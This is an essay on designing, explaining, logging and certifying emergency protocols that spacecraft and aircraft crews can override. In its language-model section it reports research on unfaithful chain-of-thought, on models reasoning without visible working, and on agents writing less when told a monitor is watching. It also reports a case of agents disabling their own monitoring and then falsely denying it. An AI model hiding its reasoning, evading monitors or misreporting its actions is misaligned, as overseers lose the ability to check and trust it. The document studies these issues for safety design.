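The crew should also know how often the protocol is likely to be wrong. About five in six of the hypothetical leak sensor's alarms are false, even though aborting on every alarm is the right choice. Astronauts who discover this in flight may reasonably conclude that the sensor is broken. If engineers explain their reasoning before launch, the crew can also dispute their judgment of how much worse a missed leak is than a needless abort, while there is still time to change the limits.

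During an emergency, the crew needs four things:

- what the system has detected
- what it is doing about it
- how long remains to cancel
- what will happen after a cancellation

Designers can easily forget to explain what the system will do after the crew overrides it. A pilot who stopped MCAS with the trim switches needed to know that it would start again five seconds later.

*Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations*, by Johannesen, Cook and Woods, discusses explanations in work such as flying and anaesthesia. In these jobs the process keeps running while people look for the fault, so an explanation can be out of date before anyone finishes reading it. A display should therefore update its existing message instead of adding new ones underneath.

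After an emergency, the crew needs to know why the system gave one response rather than another. If the protocol is scripted, engineers can rerun it with one reading changed and see whether the response changes. They might find that the protocol would have let the burn continue if the second sensor had shown normal pressure ten seconds sooner. That would help the crew decide whether to inhibit the protocol before the next burn. Engineers can do the rerun only if the system has stored the original readings.

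### A message for the leak alarm

Suppose the leak protocol allows a minute before it separates the capsule from its main engine. The pilot needs three seconds to lift the cover and press the buttons, and the software needs two more to disarm the separation bolts. The message could read as follows:

| Item | Full message | Five seconds left to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | CABIN LEAK SUSPECTED | LEAK SUSPECTED |
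| Action | ABORTING BURN. Capsule separates from main engine in 60 s. Cannot be undone. | CAPSULE SEPARATING |
| Time | Start cancelling within 55 s | CANCEL: 5 s |
| After cancelling | Burn goes ahead. Abort restarts if sensor B detects a leak. | – |
| Method | Lift cover, press both buttons | – |
| Evidence | Sensor A: pressure falling fast. Sensor B: no reading yet. Cabin temperature steady. | – |
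| Likelihood | Chance of leak 17%. Abort limit 1%. | – |

The countdown runs to the last moment the pilot can start cancelling, not to the separation. A countdown to separation would still show four seconds when it was already too late to cancel.

The evidence line has to distinguish a sensor that has not reported from one that has detected nothing wrong. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) makes the same distinction in its design for an onboard assistant, which records missing evidence, failed measurements and negative results separately. The steady temperature matters because it rules out cooling as a harmless cause of the pressure drop.

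If the display showed only the 17%, the crew would be more likely to cancel. Showing the abort limit next to it makes clear why the system is acting anyway. Engineers would have to calculate both numbers in advance, assuming an ordinary flight, so the display should leave out the 17% after a collision.

At four words a second, the full message takes about 14 seconds to read and the short one about two. When five seconds remain, the system can omit the evidence and the likelihood because the crew no longer has time to weigh them. It can omit the method because the method never changes and the crew has practised it. In this example, it can also omit the result of cancelling, because the crew knows from training that cancelling lets the burn go ahead. If that result depended on the circumstances, it would have to stay on the screen.

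Even the shortest message must state the action and the time left. It should also give the suspected cause, because several protocols might separate the capsule, and the crew may have evidence against one cause but not another. When there is only time for a message this short, it is mainly useful to a crew that has already decided whether to override, and a crew that is still undecided should let the abort run.

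Numbers, icons or graphs may present the evidence better than words. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend numbers and icons for simple situations with little uncertainty, and graphs for complex, uncertain ones. A graph of cabin pressure over the past ten minutes could show whether the pressure is still falling, as it would with a hole, or dropped once when a fan started. They also recommend giving each important signal its own sound, so the alert for an action that the crew can still cancel should sound different from an ordinary warning.

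### Do explanations improve decisions?

Researchers at Texas A&M University have studied this question with Daphne, an assistant that monitors a spacecraft's readings, suggests what might be wrong and offers procedures for fixing it. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Dutta, Josan and colleagues had people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with Daphne's help in two sessions. Daphne described the likelihood of each cause in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other. Each session included some cases with a fairly certain diagnosis and some without.

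Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. This supports showing the crew the numbers and evidence after a doubtful leak alarm, if they have time to read them.

Daphne may help experienced crews less. The participants in an early test were all graduate students, working in a virtual-reality copy of a NASA habitat used for simulated missions, according to Texas A&M Engineering. The notes to an interview with Daniel Selva, who leads the research, describe large benefits in the laboratory but mixed results with experienced crews (TWiT, 2025). That would make sense if experienced people often reached the right diagnosis without help.

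A more serious problem, seen in experiments outside spaceflight, is that explanations can make people accept wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

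Showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, many of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The formula was as easy to inspect as any scripted rule, so displaying a protocol's rule in the cockpit won't necessarily help a crew notice when the rule is wrong.

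A persuasive explanation can help one crew and harm another. Suppose it makes a crew half as likely to cancel any abort, whether or not the abort is necessary. For the invented crew that wrongly cancelled one necessary abort in ten, and so shouldn't have been able to cancel, the expected loss falls from 1.74 to 1.29. For the better crew, which wrongly cancelled one in 50 and should be able to cancel, it rises from 0.41 to 0.62. To help both crews, the explanation has to reduce wrong cancellations by a larger proportion than correct ones.

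Explanations can help the crew catch wrong advice if they make the advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much less work than solving the maze. On a spacecraft, pointing the crew to a second pressure gauge is likely to help more than explaining how the detector works.

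Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that do this with 199 participants. These interfaces reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A crew could read the pressure gauge before the display shows the likelihood of a leak if they had a minute to spare, but not if they had only five seconds.

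### Explanations from scripted rules

A scripted system can explain an action by listing the conditions that triggered the rule and the readings that met them. This explanation gives the actual cause of the action if the software generates it from the rule it just ran. If a programmer wrote the text separately, someone may later change the rule and forget to update the text.

An explanation can accurately describe why the software acted and still give the crew false information about the aircraft. On Qantas Flight 72, a truthful explanation would have been that the software lowered the nose because the angle of attack was 50 degrees, although the real angle was far smaller. That explanation could have helped, because pilots know that an airliner in level cruise doesn't fly at 50 degrees, and the number would have pointed them to the faulty air data unit. A message reading only "stall protection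 active" would also have been true, but much less useful.

An explanation should also keep a command separate from its result. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command.

A system's conclusions are harder to explain when it weighs evidence instead of checking conditions, because no single rule produces them. Strat and Lowrance (1989), in *Explaining Evidential Analyses*, noted that rule-based expert systems were widely praised for explaining their reasoning, but that systems using numerical measures of uncertainty had only rudimentary ways to do so.

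If the pieces of evidence are independent, the system can report how much each one changes the odds. In the invented example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.99/0.005, or 198. A normal reading from the second sensor then divides them by 0.995/0.01, or about 100. These two factors exactly account for the change in the estimate.

### Explanations from learned classifiers

A learned classifier has no explicit rule that the system can show the crew to explain a result. Engineers can inspect every weight in the classifier, but a pilot could not understand the result from a list of thousands of weights. Engineers therefore usually rely on methods that estimate how much each input contributed to the result.

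LIME, a widely used method, runs the classifier on many slightly altered copies of the input, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and presents the weights as the explanation. SHAP, also widely used, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the output.

Suppose a learned leak detector gives a 1% chance of a leak when all readings are ordinary. A fall in pressure alone raises this to 41%, and a running fan alone leaves it at 1%. With both, the detector has learned that the fan may explain the fall, and gives 11%. SHAP calculates the contributions like this:

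- The pressure adds 40 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after the fan, so its contribution is +25.
- The fan adds nothing if it comes first and removes 30 points if it comes after the pressure, so its contribution is −15.

Together they account for the 10-point rise from 1% to 11%. But the pressure never adds 25 points. It adds 40 with the fan off and 10 with it on. SHAP correctly averages how the output depends on the inputs, but it doesn't describe the steps the model took, and it leaves out the fact that mattered most to the crew.

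These methods also seem least reliable in the cases where crews most need them. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* tested LIME and SHAP on simulated faults in a spacecraft's thrusters and reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it. Both identified the relevant inputs accurately when the fault was severe, but did worse when the fault was subtle or the classifier was poor.

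The explanation methods may not be responsible for all of that decline. If a poor classifier identifies a healthy thruster as faulty, a faithful explanation will point to that thruster too. A crew that knows the thruster is working would then have a good reason to reject the diagnosis.

### Explanations from language models

A language model can explain any action fluently, but the explanation may have little to do with the cause. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, compares this to keeping track of ideas in a scratchpad. Showing these notes to the crew as the reason for the answer could mislead them.

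*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out when that would be justified. The information in the prompt must reach the answer through the written reasoning. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, and the model must use it. If the model can go straight from the prompt to the answer, the reasoning may be a justification for a conclusion it reached another way.

Researchers test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. On a spacecraft, the hint might be a remark in the crew's log that the leak sensor has been unreliable. The model could dismiss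 an alarm because of that remark and then write a convincing explanation that cites cabin temperature instead.

Those two models are now old, and the results depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model's written reasoning should therefore be more trustworthy for a hard diagnosis than for an easy one.

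However, models need to write down their working less and less. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. The institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

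Deciding whether a leak alarm is false probably takes less reasoning than 40 minutes of competition mathematics, though the two tasks are different. A model like Astra may be able to do it without writing anything down. Its written reasoning could still be accurate, but nobody could assume so just because the problem was hard.

The trend is likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when they predict text better or have certain design changes. Further training can also give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. According to the Chinese report, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model may therefore write different reasoning for a crew than it would write unobserved.

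The importance of knowing the model's real reason depends on when people use the explanation. During an emergency, a statement that the second sensor reads normal is useful if it is true, even if it wasn't the model's real reason, because the crew can check the sensor. Afterwards, engineers need the real reason to judge whether the model will make the right choice next time. A plausible substitute could lead them to fix the wrong thing.

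Lopez-Francos and colleagues avoid much of the problem by not using the language model to make the diagnosis. Their example comes from 14 January 2015, when an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia was leaking into the cabin. Software stopped the ventilation and the crew retreated to the Russian part of the station. Controllers traced the alarm to a faulty signal from a data unit. Restarting the unit cleared it, and measurements found no ammonia.

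In their version, set on the way to Mars, conventional software records the evidence, ranks the possible causes and checks every request. The language model chooses what to find out next from a fixed list. It might ask whether anyone noticed haze or irritation, or send a robot to measure the air. It then tells the crew what the evidence has changed. If the crew has noticed nothing unusual, a real leak becomes less likely, but the affected area stays sealed because a mistake could be deadly.

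An explanation produced this way gives the actual reason for the ranking if the language model describes the record correctly. The crew could catch mistakes if the system showed the original entries next to the model's sentences. Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype that completed a demonstration with a real robot and a simulated ammonia reading. They have not yet tested whether it helps people make better decisions.

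### European aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has binding rules on what pilots must be told, but none yet specifically for explanations from AI. Its certification specifications for large aircraft, CS-25, apply to both scripted and learned systems. Alerts must give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do. Equipment behavior that matters to the crew must be predictable and unambiguous, and the equipment must allow the crew to intervene. These rules cover most of what an emergency message should contain, but they don't require the system to explain why it chose one response over another.

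In the second issue of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA asks developers of learned systems to provide explanations that are clear, suit the user's task and expertise, and help the user judge whether the system's output is appropriate. Developers should also take urgency into account when deciding when an explanation appears, and let users ask for more detail. The leak message fits this guidance well, since its short version leaves out the evidence to suit the time available.

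EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators in September that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. In November 2025, the agency published for comment a proposal for more detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which would support the EU's AI Act. A further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace.

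A third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation. In some of these operations, the person responsible may be far away, or nobody may be present. A countdown message would then help only if it reached someone in time to cancel.

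## What the decision log must record

An explanation on a display disappears when the display changes, so investigators need a decision log to work out later whether the protocol or the crew was right. The log must record, with time stamps, what the system sensed, decided and did, and what the crew commanded.

### The fields

| Field | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings, including any the software rejected | On Qantas Flight 72, the false angles of attack explain the dive. |
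| Software and model version | An update can change the response to the same readings. |
| Active protocol, and any the crew had inhibited | Several protocols may be able to separate a capsule. |
| Estimated probability, and the limit for acting | A bad estimate and a badly chosen limit need different repairs. |
| Alternatives considered | The system may have rejected a better response, or never had one. |
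| Action commanded, and its measured result | At Three Mile Island, the valve received the signal to close and stayed open. |
| Message shown to the crew | The crew could act only on what it saw. |
| Crew commands, including those with no effect | The Qantas captain pulled back correctly, and at first nothing happened. |
| Authority transfers | At Nagoya, the pilot and the autopilot were both trying to fly. |
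| Time, from one clock | The order of events often decides who was right. |

A gap in the readings is ambiguous unless the log records the cause. UN Regulation 160, which covers crash recorders in cars, requires the recorder to indicate when a sensor has failed.

For a scripted protocol, the log can record the version number instead of the limit and the alternatives, because engineers can look both up in the script. For a learned model, the log must record the estimate itself. For a language-model agent, it must also include the agent's instructions, every document the agent read and every command it sent to other software. The log should also record the agent's written reasoning, but as output rather than as the cause of its actions.

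The version also matters when using past performance to judge the current system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a significant change. For example, a hundred alarms handled well under last year's software are weak evidence of how this year's software will perform.

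### A sample log

This invented log covers the leak alarm from the previous section. The capsule separates from its main engine after 60 seconds, and only the crew can stop the abort once it has started.

| Time | Type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:00.0 | Readings | Sensor A: 101.0 kPa, falling 0.6 kPa a minute. Sensor B: no reading yet. Cabin 22°C, steady. |
| 14:03:00.1 | Decision | Leak protocol, software 4.1. Chance of leak 16.5%, limit 1%. Expected loss: continue 16.5, abort 0.83. Choice: abort. |
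| 14:03:00.2 | Authority | Engine control passes from crew to protocol. |
| 14:03:00.3 | Action | Burn on hold. Separation bolts report armed. Separation due 14:04:00. |
| 14:03:00.4 | Display | Full leak message. Start cancelling by 14:03:55. |
| 14:03:31.0 | Readings | Sensor B: 101.3 kPa, steady. Chance of leak 0.2%. |
| 14:03:31.2 | Display | Sensor B normal. |
| 14:03:44.0 | Crew | Pilot lifts cover. |
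| 14:03:46.9 | Crew | Pilot presses both cancel buttons. |
| 14:03:48.8 | Action | Bolts report disarmed. Burn resumes. |
| 14:03:48.9 | Authority | Engine control passes from protocol to crew. |
| 14:13:00.0 | Readings | Sensors A and B: 101.3 kPa, steady. Cabin 22°C. |

The last row shows that this was a needless activation. Ten minutes later the cabin had lost no air, and sensor A had recovered.

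Suppose instead that the last row showed both sensors at 95 kPa, with the cabin still at 22°C. Cooling couldn't explain the drop, so the leak was real, sensor B had missed it, and the crew was wrong to cancel. Every earlier row would be the same, so a log that stopped when the crew cancelled would not show which of the two cases had occurred.

The log also helps investigators judge whether the crew decided well, because it shows what the crew knew when they cancelled. In both versions the pilot cancelled after a normal reading had cut the chance of a leak to 0.2%. About one in 500 such cancellations will turn out to be wrong, however careful the crew. A crew that cancelled at 14:03:20, before sensor B had reported, would have taken a 17% risk of a leak, but five times in six there would have been no leak. Investigators who looked only at the outcome would therefore approve of most of these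 risky cancellations, and would blame a careful crew in the rare case where there was a leak.

This is also why the log's timestamps must come from synchronized clocks. The pilot lifted the cover 13 seconds after sensor B's reading. If the control panel's clock ran 15 seconds slow, the log would put the pilot's action two seconds before the reading, and a sound decision based on that reading would look like a guess.

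### Keeping the recorder separate

The software that makes the decision should not keep the only record of it, because one fault could corrupt both. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for it in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. They note that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own black box to answer "Why did you just do that?" A spacecraft's display could read from a copy of the record instead.

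A separate recorder needs its own connections to the sensors and the crew's controls to be independent. Otherwise, everything it stores comes through the software that decides, and if that software loses a button press, the recorder never receives it.

The draft also gives each record a non-cryptographic checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents. This is enough to reveal accidental damage, but anyone who altered a record on purpose could calculate a new checksum to match.

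A stronger method is to give each entry a cryptographic fingerprint that also depends on the previous one, so that changing one entry changes every later fingerprint. If the spacecraft sent its latest fingerprint to Earth once a minute, which might take only 32 bytes, anyone who rewrote older entries would produce a fingerprint that didn't match the one already received. This doesn't protect against an entry that was false when the system first wrote it.

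### Storage, transmission and crashes

Most recorders overwrite their oldest data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft's flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's crash recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds.

After a near miss, a cockpit voice recorder can overwrite the evidence because it keeps running, whereas a crash stops it. One Mile at a Time's *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback* describes a 2023 case in which an American Airlines 777 taxied onto an active runway at New York's JFK airport. Investigators could not recover the cockpit conversation because the aircraft had continued its flight. AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft* reports that the NTSB had asked for longer recordings after several such losses. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder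 (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum from two hours to 25 on newly built aircraft.

A crew bound for Mars would fly on for months after a false alarm, so 25 hours would not be enough either. The recorder should lock the data around every activation until someone has copied them. How much it locks depends on the emergency. For automated cars, a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. That window suits a collision, but in the sample log it would end at 14:03:07, before sensor B had reported or the crew had acted.

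A spacecraft can store detailed readings more easily than it can transmit them. Recording 1,000 quantities ten times a second, at four bytes each, would produce about 3.5 gigabytes a day and less than a terabyte over a nine-month voyage. But over a radio link of one megabit per second, each day's data would take nearly eight hours to send. The sample log would take a fraction of a second, plus the signal's travel time. The spacecraft should therefore send the decision log at once and the detailed readings when the link is free.

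Data already sent to Earth survive whatever happens to the spacecraft, but an emergency can also disable the antenna. NASA's rule 4.3.8 requires a crewed spacecraft to make health and status data from critical systems usable for solving problems during and after the mission. According to the explanation attached to the rule, such data might save a crew from having to abort, but the rule deliberately does not specify a crash-survivable recorder and lets each programme decide which data to make available. That flexibility makes sense for gigabytes of readings but is harder to justify for a decision log, which would fit on a small protected chip.

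### Replaying a decision

Unlike a scripted protocol, a learned model may give a different output when engineers rerun it on the logged readings, even if nobody has changed it, because different processors can round intermediate sums differently. This matters near the limit. If the limit is 1%, estimates of 0.99% and 1.01% lead to opposite actions. Randomness in a language-model agent makes an exact repeat even less likely.

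The log must store the model's original output, and investigators should never rely on regenerating it. Storing the model, its settings and the starting value of its random-number generator makes an exact replay more likely, but not certain.

Repeated runs are still useful when an exact replay fails. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a document on learned driving systems that favours comparing the spread of outcomes over requiring an identical path each time. Suppose an agent dismissed a real leak alarm, and investigators rerun the case 1,000 times. If it dismisses the alarm in 30 of them, the agent has a fault that would show up in about 3% of similar alarms. If it never does, investigators should first suspect that the original decision depended on something missing from the log, though the decision may instead have been very unusual.

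### Existing rules

Flight data recorders, which Winfield and colleagues date to 1958, are the oldest of these schemes. Early ones stored navigation data and control positions, while modern ones store more than 1,000 quantities, including autopilot settings. They give a very good account of what the pilots and the aircraft did, but they were not built to capture a learned model's estimates or the options it rejected.

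UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires separate log entries for driver takeovers by switch, steering wheel, accelerator and brake. It also requires an entry whenever the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input, so an investigator can find cases where a driver tried to override the system and failed.

| Field | UN Regulation 157 | Draft ethical black box |
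|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Not in this log | Optional |
| Software version | Required | Optional |
| Action and reason | Required, from a fixed list | Optional, in free text |
| Probability and alternatives | No | No |
| Message to the person | Only requests to take over and similar events | Optional |
| Person's commands | Required for overrides | Optional |
| Authority transfers | Required | No specific field |
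| Time | Accurate to one second | Recorder's clock and robot's clock |

The draft black box standard includes more of the fields an investigator would want, but a robot could comply without recording any decisions. Regulation 157 has fewer fields and makes them compulsory. Its one-second accuracy is too coarse to show that a pilot started to cancel half a second before the deadline, although the log must preserve the order of entries with the same timestamp. The data must survive the impacts used in standard crash tests and remain readable without the car's main power. A footnote gives a suggested capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months of driving.

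The lane-keeping system may switch on only if its recorder works, and it prompts the driver to take over if the recorder fails on the road. This provision is reasonable for a convenience, but it should not carry over to emergency protocols, because a broken recorder should not prevent a spacecraft from aborting.

UN News (2026) reports that a forthcoming, broader regulation for automated driving also requires a data storage system. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes recommendations to combine time-stamped events with continuous sensor data around a trigger, which would fill the largest gap in the table.

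IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, grades how transparent an autonomous system is to several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A developer can promise investigators a particular level, and others can check it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that investigators need the sequence of internal states that led to a decision, but left open which data to record, how often and for how long. An IEEE 7001 grade doesn't specify these details for a particular spacecraft either.

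The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lives, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The article lists the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but prescribes fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A Mars mission would need to keep them much longer than six months.

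Neither article applies to most of the systems discussed so far. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which probably excludes purely scripted protocols. Civil aviation law is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, and the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that only a few other articles apply directly to products in that part of the list. The logging duties could still affect aircraft indirectly because the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*.

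### When the system's own account is wrong

Autoland falsely broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over Colorado. The message described the emergency its designers had in mind, not anything the system had measured. AIN reports that Autoland can engage when a pilot stops responding or when the cabin loses pressure, which is what happened here. An investigator with only the broadcasts would have concluded that nobody was flying and no override was possible.

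Other evidence contradicted the message. A pilot who had just taken off nearby heard one of the crew on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, reporting the loss of pressure. A good log would have recorded the cabin pressure, the reason for activation and the crew's use of the radio separately from the message the system broadcast.

Language-model agents may also falsely deny what they did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent removed a monitoring tool and then "falsely claimed" to the user that it had not.

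Investigators should interview the people involved as well as read the log. People's accounts can be inaccurate, as when the astronaut Jeremy Hansen slightly misremembered when the Artemis II leak warning came. But they can include things that no button press shows, such as whether the pilot in the sample log had read sensor B's result or simply distrusted the alarm. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with a wearable robot and had volunteer investigators interview the injured person and the witnesses, then weigh their accounts alongside the black box data.

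### Privacy and blame

Crews may hesitate to give a command if every command can become evidence against them. In the earlier example with 30 seconds before separation, 93% of crews cancelled a false abort in time. If worry about blame slowed them by three seconds, only 77% would.

Worry about blame also discourages crews from cancelling an abort. Few people will criticise a crew for letting a needless abort run, because it followed the protocol, but a crew that cancels one and turns out to be wrong will be held responsible for the decision.

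The size of this effect is unclear. Pilots have flown with recorders for decades, and their largest US union, the Air Line Pilots Association, objected to the 25-hour rule on privacy grounds. One Mile at a Time quotes the union's complaint that the law requires the NTSB to protect cockpit voice recordings but doesn't stop airlines or others from disclosing them. Rules for cars don't guarantee protection either. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group on vehicle recorders agreed that people could use the data to settle liability, though that was not the main purpose.

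Regulation 157 includes one technical protection for the driver's privacy. Where national law requires it, data read out after a crash must omit the date, the time and anything that identifies the driver. Each event is timed only in seconds before or after the trigger, so investigators can still reconstruct the sequence. This can conceal who was driving one car among millions, but it can't conceal the identities of a crew of four on the only ship near Mars.

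Astronauts therefore need limits on how others may use the log. Aviation has a partial model. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots promptly report to the confidential system that Billings helped build. A space agency could likewise promise not to punish honest overrides, with exceptions for sabotage and tampering with the log.

The decision log needs to record button presses all the time, but voices only around an activation. A long-haul crew lives in its cockpit, and recording every conversation for two years would be a serious intrusion.

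With those limits, the log probably protects crews more than it threatens them. The careful crew in the sample log could point to sensor B's reading at 14:03:31. Without the log, it would have only its word against the manufacturer's. Agencies can reduce the remaining pressure on crews to do nothing by also reviewing every needless abort that a crew failed to stop.

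## How override arrangements are tested and certified

Reviewing an override after a flight is too late to help the crew that made it, so before anyone depends on an emergency protocol, its designers have to show that it works and that letting people override it makes the operation safer. The safety benefit of overrides is harder to show because it depends on people, who differ from one another and lose skills they don't practise.

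### A test programme

Testing should start on paper and end in service, because a flaw costs more to fix the later engineers find it. The first stage is a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and how much harm it would do. For any protocol, the list includes acting needlessly and failing to act. If people can override the protocol, engineers must also ask what happens if:

- the crew cancels during a real emergency
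- the crew cancels halfway through, when part of the response is irreversible
- the software loses the command to cancel, or restarts the protocol afterwards
- the crew takes over a vehicle it can no longer control

NASA requires a human error analysis, which identifies the mistakes people might make and how each would affect the spacecraft. NASA also doesn't let designers use an emergency protocol to excuse unreliable equipment. A spacecraft must generally survive at least one failure without a catastrophe. An early return using the spacecraft's ordinary equipment can count towards this requirement, but an abort that pulls the crew away from an exploding rocket doesn't, because the explosion has already happened.

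The next stage is fault injection, in which engineers feed the software false readings and broken commands. Timing can matter as much as the fault. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers accepted a false reading only if a second spike was present when a 1.2-second hold ended. If spikes last a tenth of a second and engineers inject pairs at random intervals of up to a minute, only about one pair in 600 will expose the flaw. If they instead lengthen the interval by a tenth of a second each time, they will find it after about a dozen tests. They should test the cancel button in the same way, pressing it at every moment of the response, including just as the separation bolts fire.

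A scripted protocol usually needs only one run of each test, but engineers have to repeat each test many times for a language-model agent because its answers can vary.

Crews join the tests in the third stage, in a simulator. They should have the same training as the people who will use the system, and be as tired. Neither the crews nor the instructors who talk to them must know whether an alarm is real, since an instructor's tone of voice can reveal it. The simulator also has to reproduce everything a fault would cause, which Boeing's tests of MCAS failures did not. Even then, crews know they are in a simulator and expect trouble. Hiding a few alarms in long, uneventful sessions reduces this problem but makes each result more expensive.

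Flight or field trials then check whether the simulator accurately reproduced forces, noise and delays. Some emergencies, such as a leak in an occupied spacecraft, are too dangerous to create for a test, but engineers can fake others. For example, they can raise the ground in an aircraft's digital map so that the aircraft pulls up to avoid an imaginary hill.

These trials must check both whether the vehicle or machine obeys an override and whether it is safe afterward. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

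The last stage is monitoring in service. EASA suggests that regulators ask developers of AI systems how they will detect misuse, unexpected behaviour and declining performance once a system is in use. Regulators could reasonably ask the same about scripted protocols. If crews cancel far more aborts in service than they did in the simulator, either the alarms or the crews' trust in them may have changed.

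### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Needless activations | Activations without an emergency, divided by all occasions without an emergency |
| Wrong cancellations (*m*) | Necessary responses that crews cancel, divided by all necessary responses |
| Failures to override (1 − *c*) | Needless or harmful responses that crews let run, divided by all such responses |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the first sign of an emergency until the danger has passed |
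| Success after manual takeover | Takeovers that end safely, divided by all attempted takeovers, including those that came too late |

A false alarm rate depends heavily on whether false alarms are divided by the number of burns without a leak or by the total number of alarms. For the invented leak sensor, the first rate is only 0.5% and the second is 83%. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 0.5% false alarm rate while crews complained that most alarms were false.

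A design can also score perfectly on one measure and very poorly on another. Locking the cancel button, for example, prevents wrong cancellations, but every needless abort then runs to completion.

Average response times can hide the cases that matter most. If nine crews reach a safe state in 20 seconds and a tenth takes 100, the average is 28 seconds. That is well under a 60-second limit, but the tenth crew would have exceeded the limit and died.

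### Handling qualities

Success after a manual takeover depends partly on how easy the vehicle is to fly. Test pilots measure this with the Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper published in its present form in 1969. A pilot flies a defined task, such as landing within ten metres of a target, and then judges whether they could keep control, whether the performance was good enough with tolerable effort, and whether the vehicle was satisfactory without improvement. The answers lead to a rating from 1 to 10.

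| Rating | Pilot's judgement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Satisfactory without improvement | 1 |
| 4–6 | Good enough, but with faults that make the pilot work harder | 2 |
| 7–9 | Controllable, but not good enough with tolerable effort | 3 |
| 10 | The pilot loses control during part of the task | – |

The rating applies to a vehicle doing a particular task, so a lunar lander might be rated 2 for hovering and 5 for avoiding a boulder with little fuel left.

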